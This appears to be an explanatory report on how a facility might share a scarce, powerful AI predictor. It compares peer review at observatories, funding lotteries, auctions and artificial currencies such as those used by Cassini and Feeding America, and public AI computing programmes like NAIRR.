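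ALMA tested distributed peer review on 249 proposals before adopting it. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) reported that most participants supported using it for smaller proposals. Since 2022, ALMA has used it for everything in its main call except Large Programs, which make up about 2% of submissions. About 1,100 people now write about 16,000 reviews a year. This is more reviewing in total than the panels did in 2019, but each person does much less.

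Because applicants judge their rivals, a reviewer might improve the odds for their own proposal by ranking strong competitors low. ALMA's format limits the gain in two ways. Reviewers must rank the ten proposals they are assigned from 1 to 10, so they cannot lower one without raising others. Each reviewer also provides only one of a proposal's ten rankings, so dishonestly moving it from first place to last changes its average by 0.9 places.

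Separate pools could remove the incentive almost entirely. The example facility could divide its 1,200 applicants at random into two pools of 600, reserve 100 places for each, and have each pool review only the other's proposals. Applicants in pool A would then compete only with each other, so the marks they gave pool B could not affect their own chances. The places must be reserved because if the facility merged the two rankings, marking down pool B would help pool A again. Two friends in opposite pools could still agree to favour each other. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who has advised ALMA and ESO, studies how to detect such collusion.

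ALMA's results suggest that applicants choose much as panels did. The top 15% of proposals covered 87% of the submitted subject keywords under both systems. Proposals from North America and Europe continued to rank above average, and those from Chile and East Asia below it. East Asian proposals have ranked steadily better since Cycle 9, for reasons that Carpenter and Corvillón cannot fully explain. Both systems could still be unfair, since applicants could share any biases the panels had. Carpenter introduced distributed review at ALMA, so he is assessing his own reform, though he has far more data than its critics.

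Many users dislike it. "Most people are frustrated. It seems chaotic," Meredith MacGregor, an astronomer at Johns Hopkins University, told Physics Today. Critics object that reviewers don't discuss the proposals with one another, that graduate students may judge senior scientists, that unusual projects may not find expert readers, and that reviewers may want the same instrument for themselves. When ALMA surveyed applicants after the pilot, 31% thought the comments were better than a panel's and 35% thought they were worse.

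The observatories have good evidence against the complaint about students. In Cycle 12, ALMA had 228 reviewers rate other people's comments without seeing the author or the rank. They rated 54% high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality, and they rated students' comments about as highly as senior scientists'. Nando Patat, who runs ESO's proposal office, says junior reviewers there, if anything, give better feedback. ESO uses distributed review for about half its proposals, and he says its panels now have more time to discuss the rest.

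The complaint about expertise is harder to settle. Comments from people who said they knew little about a topic got similar ratings, but the raters judged only the written comments, and a fluent comment can still be wrong. Applicants also notice poor reviews more often than before. If 10% of reviews are bad and each applicant receives ten, about 65% will get at least one bad one (1 − 0.9^10).

The observatories largely concede that the lack of discussion is a weakness. Carpenter told Physics Today that a discussion sometimes reveals that a reviewer has misunderstood a proposal. ALMA lets reviewers read each other's anonymous comments and then change their rankings, but they changed only 6.5% of the rankings. Its science advisory committee, ASAC (2026), wants the observatory to make sure that users understand how significant this optional stage is.

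STScI kept panels for longer, partly because it wants to choose who takes part and keep domineering people out of meetings. Growing demand is now forcing it to use them less. According to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*, panels will no longer discuss most requests for 20 to 50 hours in Cycle 6. Astronomers who applied in this round may also have to review proposals in the next one or nominate a colleague to do so.

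### Proposals and reviews written by AI

Language models make proposals easier to write but not easier to judge. STScI does not blame AI for the record number of proposals, but it has warned applicants that the selection "is not a lottery" in which more entries mean better chances. It adds that, anecdotally, the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 had none accepted. The warning may not deter everyone, because where reviewers disagree as much as ALMA's do, a second proposal of equal quality gives its author another chance.

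STScI allows applicants to use AI if they disclose it, and disqualifies proposals that cite papers an AI invented. It also rejects near-identical submissions in egregious cases. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools, because that would breach confidentiality.

Human reviewers won't necessarily prefer plans written by humans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), humans and three AI models from mid-2025 each wrote a one-page plan for each of eight research ideas from experts. Four human reviewers scored the human and AI plans about equally overall, although they correctly identified which of the 32 plans AI had written. Two newer AI models scored the AI-written plans about one point higher than the human-written ones on a five-point scale.

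The experiment was small, and because the experts supplied the ideas, it does not test whether AI can invent a good project. But AI reviewers' preference for AI-written text would matter at any facility that let them rank proposals. An advantage of one point out of five could easily outweigh real differences in merit, and applicants would soon learn to have a model write their proposals.

AI could play a more limited role by assisting human reviewers. *AstroReview* (2025) presents a system of open-source language models designed for this purpose. The system assesses a telescope proposal's novelty and merit, then its feasibility and expected results, and finally checks the reliability of its own review. Running such a system on the facility's own computers would avoid sending confidential proposals to an outside company, but it would not by itself remove the bias that Liu and colleagues found.

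### From observing hours to short questions

Astronomers can justify careful review because each decision covers many hours on an expensive instrument, whereas a query to the AI may take seconds. If the example facility obtained ten reviews for each of its 1,200 proposals, and each review took an hour, it would use 12,000 hours of expert time to allocate 10,000 query units. Reviewing all 60,000 requested units as separate questions, with ten reviews each, would take 60,000 hours even at six minutes per review. That is about 35 years of full-time work for one person, and it would probably cost more than producing the answers.

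A query budget for each project is more practical. The committee would approve a research topic and a maximum of, say, 50 units, and the team would choose its questions as it went along. Scientists also need this freedom because one answer often determines what to ask next. The committee could not foresee every question, so the Guardrail would still have to check each one for danger. The operator could audit a sample to see whether teams had stayed on topic.

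The amount of review could also depend on the size of the request, as it does at JWST. The facility might give five units to anyone who passes the security check, without ranking their requests, use written reviews for ordinary projects and keep panel discussions for the largest. A small reserve would cover urgent questions, such as those in an epidemic, because users would lose much of the benefit of a fast predictor if they had to wait for an annual round.

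The example facility would need to limit how much teams' budgets grow. The median request at ALMA nearly tripled. If the facility's average successful request tripled from 50 to 150 units, it could support only 66 teams instead of 200. It could limit this growth by releasing large budgets in instalments and giving later units only to teams that had tested the answers they already had.

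## When should a lottery decide?

Reviewers disagree so much about proposals near the cutoff that winning already depends partly on luck. Partial randomisation is a lottery among proposals that passed review but that reviewers cannot reliably rank. Its supporters argue that trying to rank these proposals further takes effort and introduces bias without finding better science.

The effort can be enormous. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, cite a finding that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers per proposal to detect small differences in average scores reliably. As for bias, SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* warns that when evaluators cannot separate two proposals on quality, their subconscious views about an applicant's background or a risky idea may settle the matter. (SNSF is the Swiss National Science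 Foundation, the country's main public research funder.)

### Where chance comes in

A full lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, regardless of merit. More often, funders have reviewers remove the weak proposals first, then draw lots among the rest. In a tie-break lottery, the committee ranks proposals as usual and draws lots only among the few at the funding line.

A "golden ticket" addresses the same problem without using chance. It lets one reviewer secure a place for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, on the theory that original ideas lose out when scores are averaged. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one such vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

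The example facility could accept its 100 best proposals outright, refuse the weakest 700, and hold a lottery among the other 400 for the remaining 100 places, giving each a 25% chance. The UK's AI Research Resource, a public computing service, has also used a three-tier lottery.

How much the facility would lose by this depends on how noisy the scores are. The table keeps the earlier assumptions about how much reviewers agree, and treats their shared opinion of a proposal as its true quality. The last column shows how far the winners' average quality falls, in standard deviations, when the draw is used instead of accepting the top 200.

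| Reviewers per proposal | Chance that a proposal ranked 101–200 is truly better than one ranked 201–500 | Average quality lost through the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.10 |

A lottery loses less quality when the scores are noisier. But ranking does better than a lottery in every row of the table, so the claim that a fine-grained ranking adds no quality is too strong. The true loss from a lottery may be smaller than the table suggests, because reviewers can agree out of shared prejudice as well as shared insight.

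The draw also saves expert time only if the facility reviews proposals less thoroughly beforehand. With ten reviewers per proposal, review would still take 12,000 hours. Using three would cut this to 3,600 hours, but on the same assumptions it would lower the winners' average quality by another 0.24 standard deviations, more than the draw itself does.

### A rule for who enters the draw

The 100–400–700 split is arbitrary, and an applicant in place 501 could fairly ask why the draw stopped at 500. Heyard and colleagues designed a method for SNSF that sets the boundaries from the scores. It starts with a statistical model in which each score reflects the proposal's true quality, the strictness of the person who gave it, and random error. The model then estimates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of its rivals. A proposal's expected rank is

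ER = 1 + the sum, over all its rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good

A proposal has an expected rank of 1.3 (1 + 0.2 + 0.1) if it has two rivals, one with a 20% chance of being at least as good and the other with a 10% chance. The funder sorts proposals by expected rank and places a provisional line at the last one it can fund. Each rank has a 50% credible interval, a range with an even chance of containing the true rank. The funder accepts proposals whose interval is wholly above the line, rejects those whose interval is wholly below it, and holds a lottery among those whose interval includes it.

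The arithmetic is easier if this rule is applied to estimated quality instead of rank. The example facility would then accept 98 proposals outright if each had ten reviewers, and another 255 would enter a draw for the remaining 102 places. With three reviewers each, it would accept 48 outright, and 462 would draw for 152 places. With one reviewer each, 766 would draw for 188 places. The choice of a 50% interval matters just as much, because a 95% interval would put far more proposals into the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a political choice, made to keep the draws small.

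Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) point out in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder who believes its own statistical model does not need a lottery to get the best expected result. A lottery's expected result is an average over the fixed selections it might produce, so it can't be higher than that of the best selection. They argue that randomising makes sense when the funder does not trust any model enough to put probabilities on its errors.

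Their alternative, called MERIT, uses only the intervals. It sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximise the number of the best proposals the funder can expect to pick under the least favourable ranking the intervals allow. Suppose four proposals with overlapping intervals compete for two places. A funder that picks two by judgement may miss both of the best ones. If it gives all four a 50% chance, it will pick one of the best two on average, whatever the true order is.

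MERIT also guarantees that a proposal never wins while a clearly better one loses, as can happen in an ordinary lottery above a threshold. Both MERIT and the Swiss rule can still behave oddly. When Goldberg and colleagues reran the Swiss rule on real data from 2020, adding a 90th place cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%, because the extra place moved the line and brought more rivals into the draw. Applicants may find MERIT hard to follow, and it assumes that everyone asks for the same amount, which is true at the example facility but would not be at most real ones.

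The choice of interval matters more than the choice between these methods. For the same 353 Swiss proposals, intervals from the statistical model put about 4% into the draw under either method. When Goldberg and colleagues built the intervals more cautiously, by filling in each missing score with the lowest and the highest possible mark, 27% went in. An operator could therefore make the lottery larger or smaller by changing how it measures uncertainty, so it should decide how it will calculate the intervals before it sees the proposals.

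### What funders did

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to draw lots for grants. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, describe its Explorer Grants, which have paid NZ$150,000 each for untested but potentially transformative ideas since 2013. Three panel members read each anonymous application and vote yes or no, and an application with two yes votes enters the draw. From 2013 to 2019 the panels turned down 308 of 394 applications. Of the 86 that passed, 56 won and only 30 lost by chance. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every application that passed, so none lost by chance in those years.

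Germany's Volkswagen Foundation first used a lottery in 2017 for "Experiment!", a scheme for risky research. Staff shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. A jury of eight approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the draw. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) summarises a talk by the foundation's programme director, Ulrike Bischler, who reported that more women, early-career researchers and people from small fields won grants after the change. Publications, patents and later careers were very similar for grantees selected by jury and by lottery. If the jury could identify the best proposals, its choices should have done better, though a modest difference would be hard to detect with so few grants.

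SNSF uses lots much less often. After a pilot from 2018 to 2020, it allowed panels to break ties by lot in all its schemes. Staff put numbered slips into opaque capsules, and someone is filmed drawing the capsules from a clear bowl. In the pilot, panels drew lots for 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. In March 2021, the first round of project grants to use lots, they affected 9 of 278 proposals. Lots used this rarely can have little effect on who gets funded overall.

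The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run a much larger trial since 2022. Its Fellows check whether applications for grants of up to £10,000 meet a quality threshold, and the Academy then draws lots among those that do. In the latest round it funded 19% of applications, making 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. About 60% of applicants passed the threshold in earlier rounds, so someone who passes probably has about a one in three chance of a grant.

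The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that Asian and British Asian researchers rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners. Their share of awards was two points below their share of applications both before and after the switch to partial randomisation. The gain therefore seems to come from who applied, and the draw did little to close the gap. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (2025), by Thomas, Barnett and Emond (who works for the Academy), compares the scheme with two Academy fellowships. It attributes about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch, with a disproportionate rise among Asian applicants.

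Another German foundation held its lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied the foundation's Freiraum scheme for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024, 6,033 people sent in a short outline, the foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals, and reviewers chose 152 winners. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, 68% less than if everyone who wanted to write a full proposal had done so. The estimate depends on applicants' own accounts of their hours and intentions. Women's share of awards rose from 38% to 47%, but the earlier system was first come, first served, so the rise is weak evidence of how a lottery compares with ordinary review.

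### Objections to drawing lots

A lottery makes no use of what review scores show about the proposals in it. Wang tested how much this matters by comparing rules for filling extra places at a computer science conference from 10,625 papers it had rejected. When the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted, the papers with the highest average scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than those chosen by lottery. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than those chosen by lottery, which weakens the case for golden tickets.

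Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including very poor ones, so it discarded more information than a draw near the cutoff would. Conference papers also differ from research plans, and average citations cannot show whether a lone supporter is better at spotting a rare breakthrough. Wang cites a closer test, in which extra government money let a US health institute fund 165 grant projects below its usual line alongside 458 above it. The two groups' citation impact per dollar did not clearly differ, so a narrow draw probably does little harm. Where scores are fairly reliable, though, choosing the next-highest average score is a better way to fill a place than a wide lottery or a golden ticket.

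Lotteries might also attract weak applications. The British Academy's applicant numbers rose by about 70% after it introduced a lottery. Quality seems to have held up, since about 60% of applications passed the threshold in each round, although this doesn't show how the new applicants compare with those before 2022. In New Zealand, 75% of the applicants who answered a survey said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their application. They still had to convince a panel first. A predictor's operator would need to limit each team to one entry, or a team could improve its odds by submitting several adequate proposals.

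Some researchers think that using a lottery means abdicating judgement. The Volkswagen Foundation replies that lotteries supplement peer review and cannot replace it, and in New Zealand the panels made most of the refusals. Surveys show qualified support. Liu and colleagues found that 63% of respondents accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants but only 40% for other kinds of grant. Support was 78% among winners and 44% among those the panels had declined. Only 39% of those surveyed responded, so the true figures could be quite different. Freiraum's applicants split almost evenly between the lottery and conventional review, and only 35% thought the lottery was fairer.

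A refusal by lot may nevertheless be easier to accept than a refusal on merit. SNSF tells applicants when lots decided their case, so the losers learn that their proposal was very good. The British Academy's chief executive says in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants are more accepting of the result. That is the funder's view, and the applicants may see it differently.

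A predictor's operator would be abdicating its responsibility if it let chance decide anything about safety. The operator should finish screening users and topics before the draw, so that it would be willing to serve every proposal entered.

### The draw as an experiment

Successful applicants usually go on to publish more than unsuccessful ones, but they may have been better scientists to begin with. In a lottery, the winners and losers have passed the same review and are separated only by chance, so any later difference between the two groups is an estimate of the award's effect.

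New Zealand's draw made possible the first such experiment in medical research funding. HERC, a health economics centre at the University of Oxford, reports that researchers followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% credible interval from 0.67 to 1.39. Funding might have cut output by a third or raised it by almost 40%, so its effect remains very uncertain. The British Academy is running a larger trial, which should give a better estimate. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because two-year grants need longer to show results.

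The example facility could compare 100 lottery winners with 300 losers each year. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in whatever outcome it measured, or about a fifth of a standard deviation if it pooled three years of data. It would have to follow the losers as carefully as the winners. It would also learn only about middling proposals, since the 100 best never enter the draw. If winners had to publish their answers at once, the losers could use them too, and the comparison would understate the effect of access.

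## Should queries be sold?

Committees and lotteries let applicants ask for as much as they like. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) describes how NASA teams that expected to get less than they wanted asked for more than they needed, because they lost nothing if a request was refused. Managers could not tell which requests were padded, so they tried to please everyone or cut everyone equally. A price discourages padding, because a team has to give something up for every unit it claims.

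### Ways of charging

At a fixed price, anyone who passes the security check can buy queries at a posted rate, as vetted users of Anthropic's Mythos do. If demand at that price exceeds capacity, the operator still has to choose among the people waiting. An auction sets the price at which demand matches capacity. With tiered prices, a drug company might pay more than a university for the same query. With tradable budgets, the operator gives each user an allowance of query units or artificial currency that users can trade or bid with, so no real money has to change hands.

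The main argument for selling queries is that a team knows what else it could do to answer its question and how much a delay would hurt, while the operator and outside reviewers can only guess. When queries have a price, teams with a cheap alternative drop out without anyone having to identify them. Sales for real money also bring in revenue, which can pay for more computing.

The main condition for this argument, given by Prendergast (2015) in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, is that willingness to pay must match the aims of the organisation allocating the resource. He gives kidneys for transplant as a case where society doubts that it does and forbids sales. Basic research often fails this condition too, because most of the benefit goes to people who will never pay the team that did the work. The buyer's use must also not harm anyone else, since a bid reflects only what the buyer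 stands to gain.

### A firm and a university bid for the same slot

Suppose the example facility sells one slot of 50 query units in a second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It makes sense to bid what the slot is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay.

A firm values the slot at $2 million and bids that much. A university has a project that would be worth $10 million to the public, but the university has only $50,000 and bids all of it. The firm wins and pays $50,000. Even if the firm's $2 million counts in full as a benefit to society, the public is $8 million worse off than if the university had won.

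The university lost because of its budget. If a government research funder gave it $2.1 million to bid with, it would win and pay $2 million, which would go back to the government if the government also owned the facility. But the funder would first have to work out that the project was worth $10 million, which review committees find hard to judge.

Suppose each bidder instead gets 100 points of an artificial currency that is worthless outside the auction. With only one slot, neither has any reason to hold points back, so both bid 100 and a coin toss decides. The average result is worth $6 million, which is better than $2 million, but only because the university now wins half the time.

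Points work better when there are several things to buy. Suppose a second slot later in the year is worth $1.8 million to the firm and almost nothing to the university, and the minimum bid is one point. The university stakes all 100 points on the earlier slot. If the firm matches that bid, it has no points left for the later slot and gets only a coin toss worth $1 million on average. It bids on the later slot instead, where it is sure of $1.8 million. The two slots together produce $11.8 million, compared with $3.8 million if the firm had bought both with dollars.

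The points showed only that the firm had a good substitute and the university didn't. They were not evidence that the university's project was worth five times as much. If only the university had had a good substitute, the firm could have won the earlier slot even though the public would have gained less.

### Experiments for the Space Station and the Shuttle

Economists began testing markets for space missions in the 1980s, when NASA was planning its Space Station. In *Allocating Uncertain and Unresponsive Resources*, Banks, Ledyard and Porter (1989) studied a problem with fixed capacity, uncertain supply or demand, and users who could not easily reduce their requests. They give supercomputer scheduling as another example, which makes the problem similar to allocating a predictor's queries.

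In laboratory experiments, ordinary markets and administrative procedures both performed badly, achieving only 60–65% of the greatest possible total value in one example. Two new auctions, in which networked computers helped bidders to coordinate, did significantly better. *The Design of Mechanisms to Allocate Space Station Resources* reports similar tests in which auctions beat first come, first served but still fell well short of the greatest possible value. So a market's design matters a great deal, and a badly designed one may do no better than an administrator.

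NASA adopted neither the Space Station proposals nor a similar one for antenna time on its Deep Space Network. According to Wessen and Porter, people saw how a market could work but thought the consequences of failure would be too great. The research was useful elsewhere. *A New and Improved Design for Multiobject Iterative Auctions* combined one of the 1989 auctions with the format the US government used to sell radio spectrum, and the combined design outperformed both in experiments.

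*A Market-Based Mechanism for Allocating Space Shuttle Secondary Payload Priority* (Ledyard, Porter and Wessen, 2000) later proposed that organisations inside NASA use budgets of artificial currency to bid for small-payload priority on the Space Shuttle. An algorithm would then fill each flight. In the paper's experiments, most participants did better than under NASA's own ranking, and the few who did worse lost little.

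### Trading on the Cassini mission

The Cassini mission, launched towards Saturn in 1997, used a market to allocate resources. *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (Matson, 2010), written by the mission's project scientist, explains the rules. On most missions, a manager holds a reserve of money, mass and electrical power and gives it to instrument teams that run into trouble. Teams therefore hide any surplus so that the manager won't take it back, and those that declare a crisis early get the most help.

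The Cassini mission gave its whole reserve, about 15%, to the leaders of the instrument teams at the start. They could trade mass, power, data rate and a particular year's funding with one another. The mission guaranteed a place on the spacecraft to any instrument delivered on time and within its resources. Trades were voluntary and final, though three senior managers could veto them. A broker and a computer program helped arrange exchanges among several teams. For instance, one team could give mass to a second, which paid a third, which gave power to the first.

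All 18 instruments flew. Wessen and Porter, who count twelve instrument teams, report that costs grew by less than 1% and payload mass fell by 7%. *On System Engineering a Barter-Based Re-Allocation of Space System Key Development Resources* reports that costs grew by an average of 73.77% for 26 sets of instruments whose managers had reallocated resources by expert judgement, but fell by an average of 1.55% on the two missions that used trading, Cassini and the Earth-observing satellite Terra.

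That is a huge difference, but it is based on two missions. Managers willing to try trading may also have been better at controlling costs in other ways, and the promise of a place on board may explain some of the difference. The people who report the success also ran or promoted the system.

Cassini's teams traded only after NASA had selected them, and access to a predictor could work the same way. A committee could choose 200 teams, give each 50 units, and let them trade. A team whose first ten answers settled its question could exchange the other 40 units for units next year. *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, which describes the experiments behind Cassini's exchange, found that different trading rules produced different results, so the facility should test its rules before relying on them.

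### Feeding America's artificial currency

The largest of these markets distributes food. Feeding America, a US charity, shares donations among about 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank furthest below its fair share, which it calculated from population and poverty. It knew little about what each food bank had in stock, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, whose warehouse was already full of them. A food bank that refused a load moved down the list as if it had accepted. A pound of crisps also counted as much toward a food bank's share as a pound of chicken.

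Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the replacement. Feeding America could have learned what each food bank wanted by charging real money, but the areas with the most hunger are often the least able to raise funds. The charity therefore invented a currency called shares and gave more of it to needier areas. Its formula gives people below the poverty line a weight of 0.73, people with incomes up to 185% of that line 0.22, and everyone else 0.05.

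Food banks submit sealed bids in shares twice a day, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. The designers considered a second-price auction but decided that food banks would find a first-price auction clearer. At midnight, all the shares spent that day go back to the food banks according to need. If Los Angeles spends a lot of shares on frozen chicken, the other food banks get most of those shares that night. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly for a truckload, and a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

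One director told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He opposed the market but later became one of its happiest users, picking up large amounts of food for very few shares. He could do this because food banks with rich local donors already had plenty of staples and saved their shares for the most desirable loads.

Within seven months, 97% of food banks had won at least one load. The system handled 192 million pounds of food in that time, compared with about 140 million in a normal year, although Prendergast can't show how much of the increase the market caused. The designers also set up a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, but by 2015 it had never met.

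Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, used data from 26,617 auctions to estimate what would have happened under the old system. He found that the market raised welfare by the same amount as a 32.7% increase in food would have, and that 87.9% of food banks were better off on average. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 17.1%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

Altmann also estimated that about 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how strongly they wanted a load. Another 48% came from auctioning many loads at once instead of one at a time, which let food banks see everything on offer before they chose. A predictor's operator could get some of this second benefit by allocating slots in batches, though Altmann did not test batches without bidding.

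The market was too slow for fresh produce, which spoils, so by 2015 Feeding America had decided to give produce to whichever food bank could collect it fastest. Other food is still auctioned twice a day, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank winning a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares.

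Food banks all want to feed people, so a high bid is good evidence of need. But researchers also compete for careers, prizes and patents, so a team might spend all its points on a fashionable question to beat a rival by a month, which would do the public little good.

### Equal budgets for university courses

Some business schools give students points to bid for places on popular courses. One weakness of this method, which Prendergast mentions, is that students want a whole timetable but have to bid on each course separately. A student with 100 points might bid 60 on one course and 40 on another. If the winning bids are 61 and 41, she gets neither, although she had enough points to win either one.

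Eric Budish, another economist at the University of Chicago, designed a system that avoids this. Students tell a computer how much they value different courses and combinations, and each gets a nearly equal budget. The computer looks for prices that let every student have the best timetable they can afford without significantly overfilling any course. The budgets have to differ slightly because if two students with identical budgets and wishes competed for one remaining place, any price would let both have it or neither.

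The Wharton School in Philadelphia replaced its points auction with a version of this system in 2013. In earlier laboratory tests with Wharton students, the new system had produced fairer and more efficient timetables than the auction.

A predictor's users would also want to request answers and laboratory time together. Fifty answers about enzymes are of little use to a team that cannot get laboratory time to test them. An operator that controlled both resources could allow joint requests, but each team would have to describe its preferences in detail, and the operator would need to explain prices produced by a complicated computation.

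### Free for published work, full cost for private work

Synchrotrons at US national laboratories combine peer review with a price. Researchers who will publish their results pay nothing for beamtime, while users who want to keep their results private pay the full cost. Brookhaven National Laboratory set the private rate at its NSLS-II synchrotron at $790 an hour for the 2026 fiscal year. Paying users must deposit the whole estimated cost in advance if a job will cost $25,000 or less or finish within 60 days.

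This arrangement lets firms use a public facility without a public subsidy, and it gives them a reason to publish when secrecy isn't worth the fee. But the fee is based on costs, so it does not rise with demand. If the example facility cost $10 million a year to run, the full cost would be $1,000 per unit, or $50,000 for a slot. A firm that valued the slot at $2 million would find that very cheap, and so would many others. The operator would have to cap private use and choose among the firms, perhaps by auction.

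It could, for example, auction 40 of its 200 slots to private users and keep 160 free for published research. If the auctioned slots sold for an invented price of $1 million each, they would bring in $40 million. At an equally invented $1,000 per unit, that would buy 40,000 more units and raise free capacity from 8,000 units to 48,000. Free users gain whenever a slot sells for more than the $50,000 it costs to replace its 50 units.

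This cross-subsidy works only if money can buy more capacity. At the earlier rate of referrals, 40,000 more questions would need about nine more expert reviewers. The facility could afford them but might not find them. If a fixed risk budget limited capacity, the facility could not buy more, and each slot sold would leave one fewer for free users.

### Wealth, danger and resale

The most obvious objection to selling queries is that rich countries would buy most of them. A reserve of free slots partly addresses this, since poorer countries would not have to compete with firms for every query. An artificial currency goes further because the operator can set budgets by need, but the countries would have to agree on a formula. Feeding America could use poverty to measure the needs of its food banks, but there is no equally accepted measure of how much a country needs scientific answers.

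Equal budgets also wouldn't make users equal, because some laboratories have other powerful AI systems. Like the food banks with rich local donors, these laboratories would save their points for questions that only the predictor could answer and leave the easier ones to everyone else. In the food market, this behavior helped poorer food banks, which got more food for their shares. With a predictor, it could leave poorer countries with many routine answers and few of the discoveries.

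Prices are most misleading when an answer is dangerous. If a firm would gain $2 million from an answer that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to others, the expected damage is $10 million, so society is better off if the answer isn't sold. The firm would still outbid most universities. In theory the operator could add $10 million to the price, but it would need a good estimate of the risk, and a buyer who intended the harm might pay anyway. The operator should therefore screen users and questions before any sale, as it would before a lottery. The screeners should not depend on the revenue, or they will be under pressure to approve the best customers.

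Hoarding is easier to deal with. Cassini's teams had good reason to trade spare mass and power, which would be worthless after launch. Query units that expired at the end of the year would give teams the same reason to trade, though they might waste their last units on trivial questions unless they could exchange them for next year's units.

Resale is harder to control. Feeding America lets food banks sell surplus food for shares and taxes the sale at 10%, partly because a food bank with food to sell probably has other good sources. Nobody can exchange shares for money. A predictor's operator would likewise have to ban selling points for money, or rich users could buy them from poor ones and undo the equal budgets. It would also have to limit trades to users it had vetted.

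Even then, a team could use its free points to get an answer and quietly sell a copy to a company. An artificial currency would do little to prevent this, but requiring teams to publish their answers would give the company much less reason to pay.

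## What have public AI computing programmes shown?

Several governments give researchers free computing time for AI, and some also arrange free use of commercial AI models. These programmes are the closest public counterpart to a facility that shares a predictor. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched as a pilot in January 2024.

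Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies joined the pilot at the start, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. A year earlier, a federal task force had recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion to such a resource. The American Institute of Physics reports that NSF instead funded the pilot from agencies' existing resources, supplemented by in-kind donations from industry.

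### How NAIRR handles a request

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Michael, Middelkoop and Hart, 2026) sets out the rules for using the pilot's resources. Researchers must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, but for most resources they need not be US citizens. Their projects must involve AI, and they must finish using the resources within 12 months and make their results openly available.

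She can send a proposal of up to three pages at any time, and at least two reviewers read it in a round held about once a month. They consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, can start soon, is technically feasible and needs the resources. They also judge the team's experience and how it calculated its request. A matching committee then assigns each chosen project to a computer or service and may change the amount. Every organisation that provides a resource has a representative on this committee. She should hear within three months, about half as long as JWST applicants wait.

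The calculation matters a great deal. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, compare the reviewer's job to grading a maths problem. They also warn applicants to show that they have worked at a similar scale before, which is easiest for teams that already had a large computer. NAIRR now offers newcomers Start-Up projects, which provide a small allocation on one resource for up to three months, with a decision within two weeks. Teams can use this allocation to measure what a full project would need. A predictor's operator could offer similar trial allocations to users who don't yet know how many query units their questions take.

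NAIRR also provides closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. One sample request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent comes from a public data portal with about a million users a month, and is for $16,000 of OpenAI's GPT-4o over a year. The monthly cost in the request is slightly miscalculated as $1,335. At the prices quoted, 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens would cost $1,375 a month.

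### Who has received access

The table combines figures from DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), Antypas's *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025), and NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), *NAIRR at 2 years* and September 2026 announcement. The agencies don't always count the same thing, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

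| Date | Awards | States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | first 35 projects | not given |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects, from more than 600 requests | 42 |
| After 18 months | over 400 research teams and educators | 48 |
| After two years | more than 600 research teams | 50 |
| September 2026 | over 800 research projects | not given |

In April 2025 NAIRR appeared far less crowded than JWST, with about 1.7 requests for every project it approved, compared with about 11 for JWST in its Cycle 5. This comparison is imprecise because some of NAIRR's 600 requests may still have been under review. The matching committee can also cut a request, so a team may count as approved with much less computing than it wanted. The ratio of hours requested to hours granted would measure scarcity better.

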